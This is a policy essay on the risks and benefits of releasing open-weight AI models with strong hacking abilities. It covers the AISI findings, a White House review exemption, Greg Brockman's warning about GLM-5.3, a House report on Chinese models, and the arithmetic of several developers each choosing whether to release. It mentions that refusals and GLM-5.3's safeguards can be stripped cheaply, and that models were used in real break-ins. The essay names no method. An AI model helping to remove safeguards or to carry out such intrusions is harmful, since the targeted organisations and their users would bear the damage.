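AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety but that several could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination. The prospects are best in biology, where a developer could filter the training data, test how easily fine-tuning restores the missing knowledge, and give outside testers time to look for problems. Filtering is less promising for hacking, and refusals are easy to remove, so a developer who wants to meaningfully reduce the risk has to release a less capable model or delay the release.

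### What people would lose

Restricting open weights would also disadvantage defenders and researchers. After DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent researchers could study the safety of a near-frontier system without needing the developer's permission. Companies would lose the option of hosting models privately, which also protects them from a shutdown like the one that affected Fable 5's users in June.

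Openness also helps people whom closed programmes exclude. Z.ai said that open-source maintainers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model providers should not control them. Z.ai benefits commercially from this argument, but Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during a break-in at the company supports it. Many of these people still can't run the largest models on their own hardware. Cornelißen puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB and calls the hardware requirement brutal, so a volunteer maintainer would probably have to rent a machine or use a hosted service.

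How much a restriction harms users depends heavily on how long it lasts. Most safety researchers and businesses could wait two weeks or even three months for a new model, particularly if they already had its predecessor. An incident responder facing a new kind of attack might not be able to wait. A permanent ban would deny all of them private hosting and the freedom to study or adapt the strongest models, so it needs a much stronger justification than a delay.

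### An exemption and a warning

In August the White House planned to exempt open-weight models from its voluntary review, according to three unnamed people familiar with the policy (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the exemption applied to American companies' models. The framework was unpublished, so outsiders could not check its wording or easily tell whether it later changed.

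The exemption had some logic, because open models were less capable than the best closed ones and the administration did not want regulation to make American companies lose ground to China. But an open-weight developer cannot withdraw a model after release, so it has more need than a closed developer to find dangers beforehand. The exemption could also reward a company for publishing the weights of a powerful model, since the company would avoid a review that a closed competitor felt obliged to accept.

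Nine days after those reports, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios wrote that day that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the announcement in a blog post, *The Defender’s Window*, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* dates to 17 August. He warned that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but his post linked to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* points out.

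OpenAI competes with Z.ai and sells some of the tools Brockman recommends, but he did not ask for a ban on open weights. He urged organisations to give their security teams AI agents immediately and fix the flaws they already know about. As an example, he described asking GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, to examine his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Many were probably not exploitable on their own, but the example shows that ordinary defenders could do some useful work without waiting for trusted access.

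Brockman also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by tightening its safety requirements, a step that would come too late for an open-weight model already released.

### The House report

On 20 November Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had spent seven months investigating, and their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen compared the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

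*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models. Congress was already considering a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

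These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese developers and the risk that a model behaves in ways its users have not detected, but they would not keep the models from attackers. The chairmen say that someone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing, and an attacker willing to do that would ignore an American purchasing rule. They cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn, which reportedly involved a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Limits on what American contractors may use would not have prevented those breaches. A strict ban could also hurt some defenders, if a contractor in Hugging Face's position could no longer use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in.

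A new open-weight model adds little risk if it is no better at hacking than those already available, whatever country it comes from. Promoting American models of this kind therefore conflicts little with restricting dangerous ones. The conflict would become serious if an American company wanted to publish a model well ahead of its Chinese competitors.

### One release is enough

A developer that holds back its weights delays attackers only until somebody else publishes a comparable model. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, attackers would probably have had to wait roughly two to three months longer, until November, for the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would have given defenders more time than Z.ai's two-week delay did, but Z.ai would have lost much of the goodwill and business that open models attract.

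The risk that someone releases a dangerous model grows as more developers become able to build one. Suppose five companies can each build an equally dangerous model, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding it back. The chance that all five hold back is 33 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the chance that all five hold back is 77 per cent.

National rules can make companies in one country act together, but they don't bind developers elsewhere. The United States can regulate American developers, cloud companies and buyers, and it can restrict exports of the chips that foreign developers need. It cannot order Chinese developers such as Z.ai or Moonshot to keep their weights private. Beijing could, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such limits could delay attackers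 outside China even if Beijing's motives were commercial or strategic. They would also deny foreign defenders new models, and copies already downloaded would remain usable.

Governments can do some useful work without agreeing on restrictions, such as testing a model before its weights are released. On 23 July, NIST published a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, about a week before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Defenders could therefore learn something about the model's abilities before attackers could run it privately. The results were fairly reassuring, because K3 was well behind the best closed models at building exploits. If they had been worse, Moonshot could still have postponed the release, though neither government could have forced it to.
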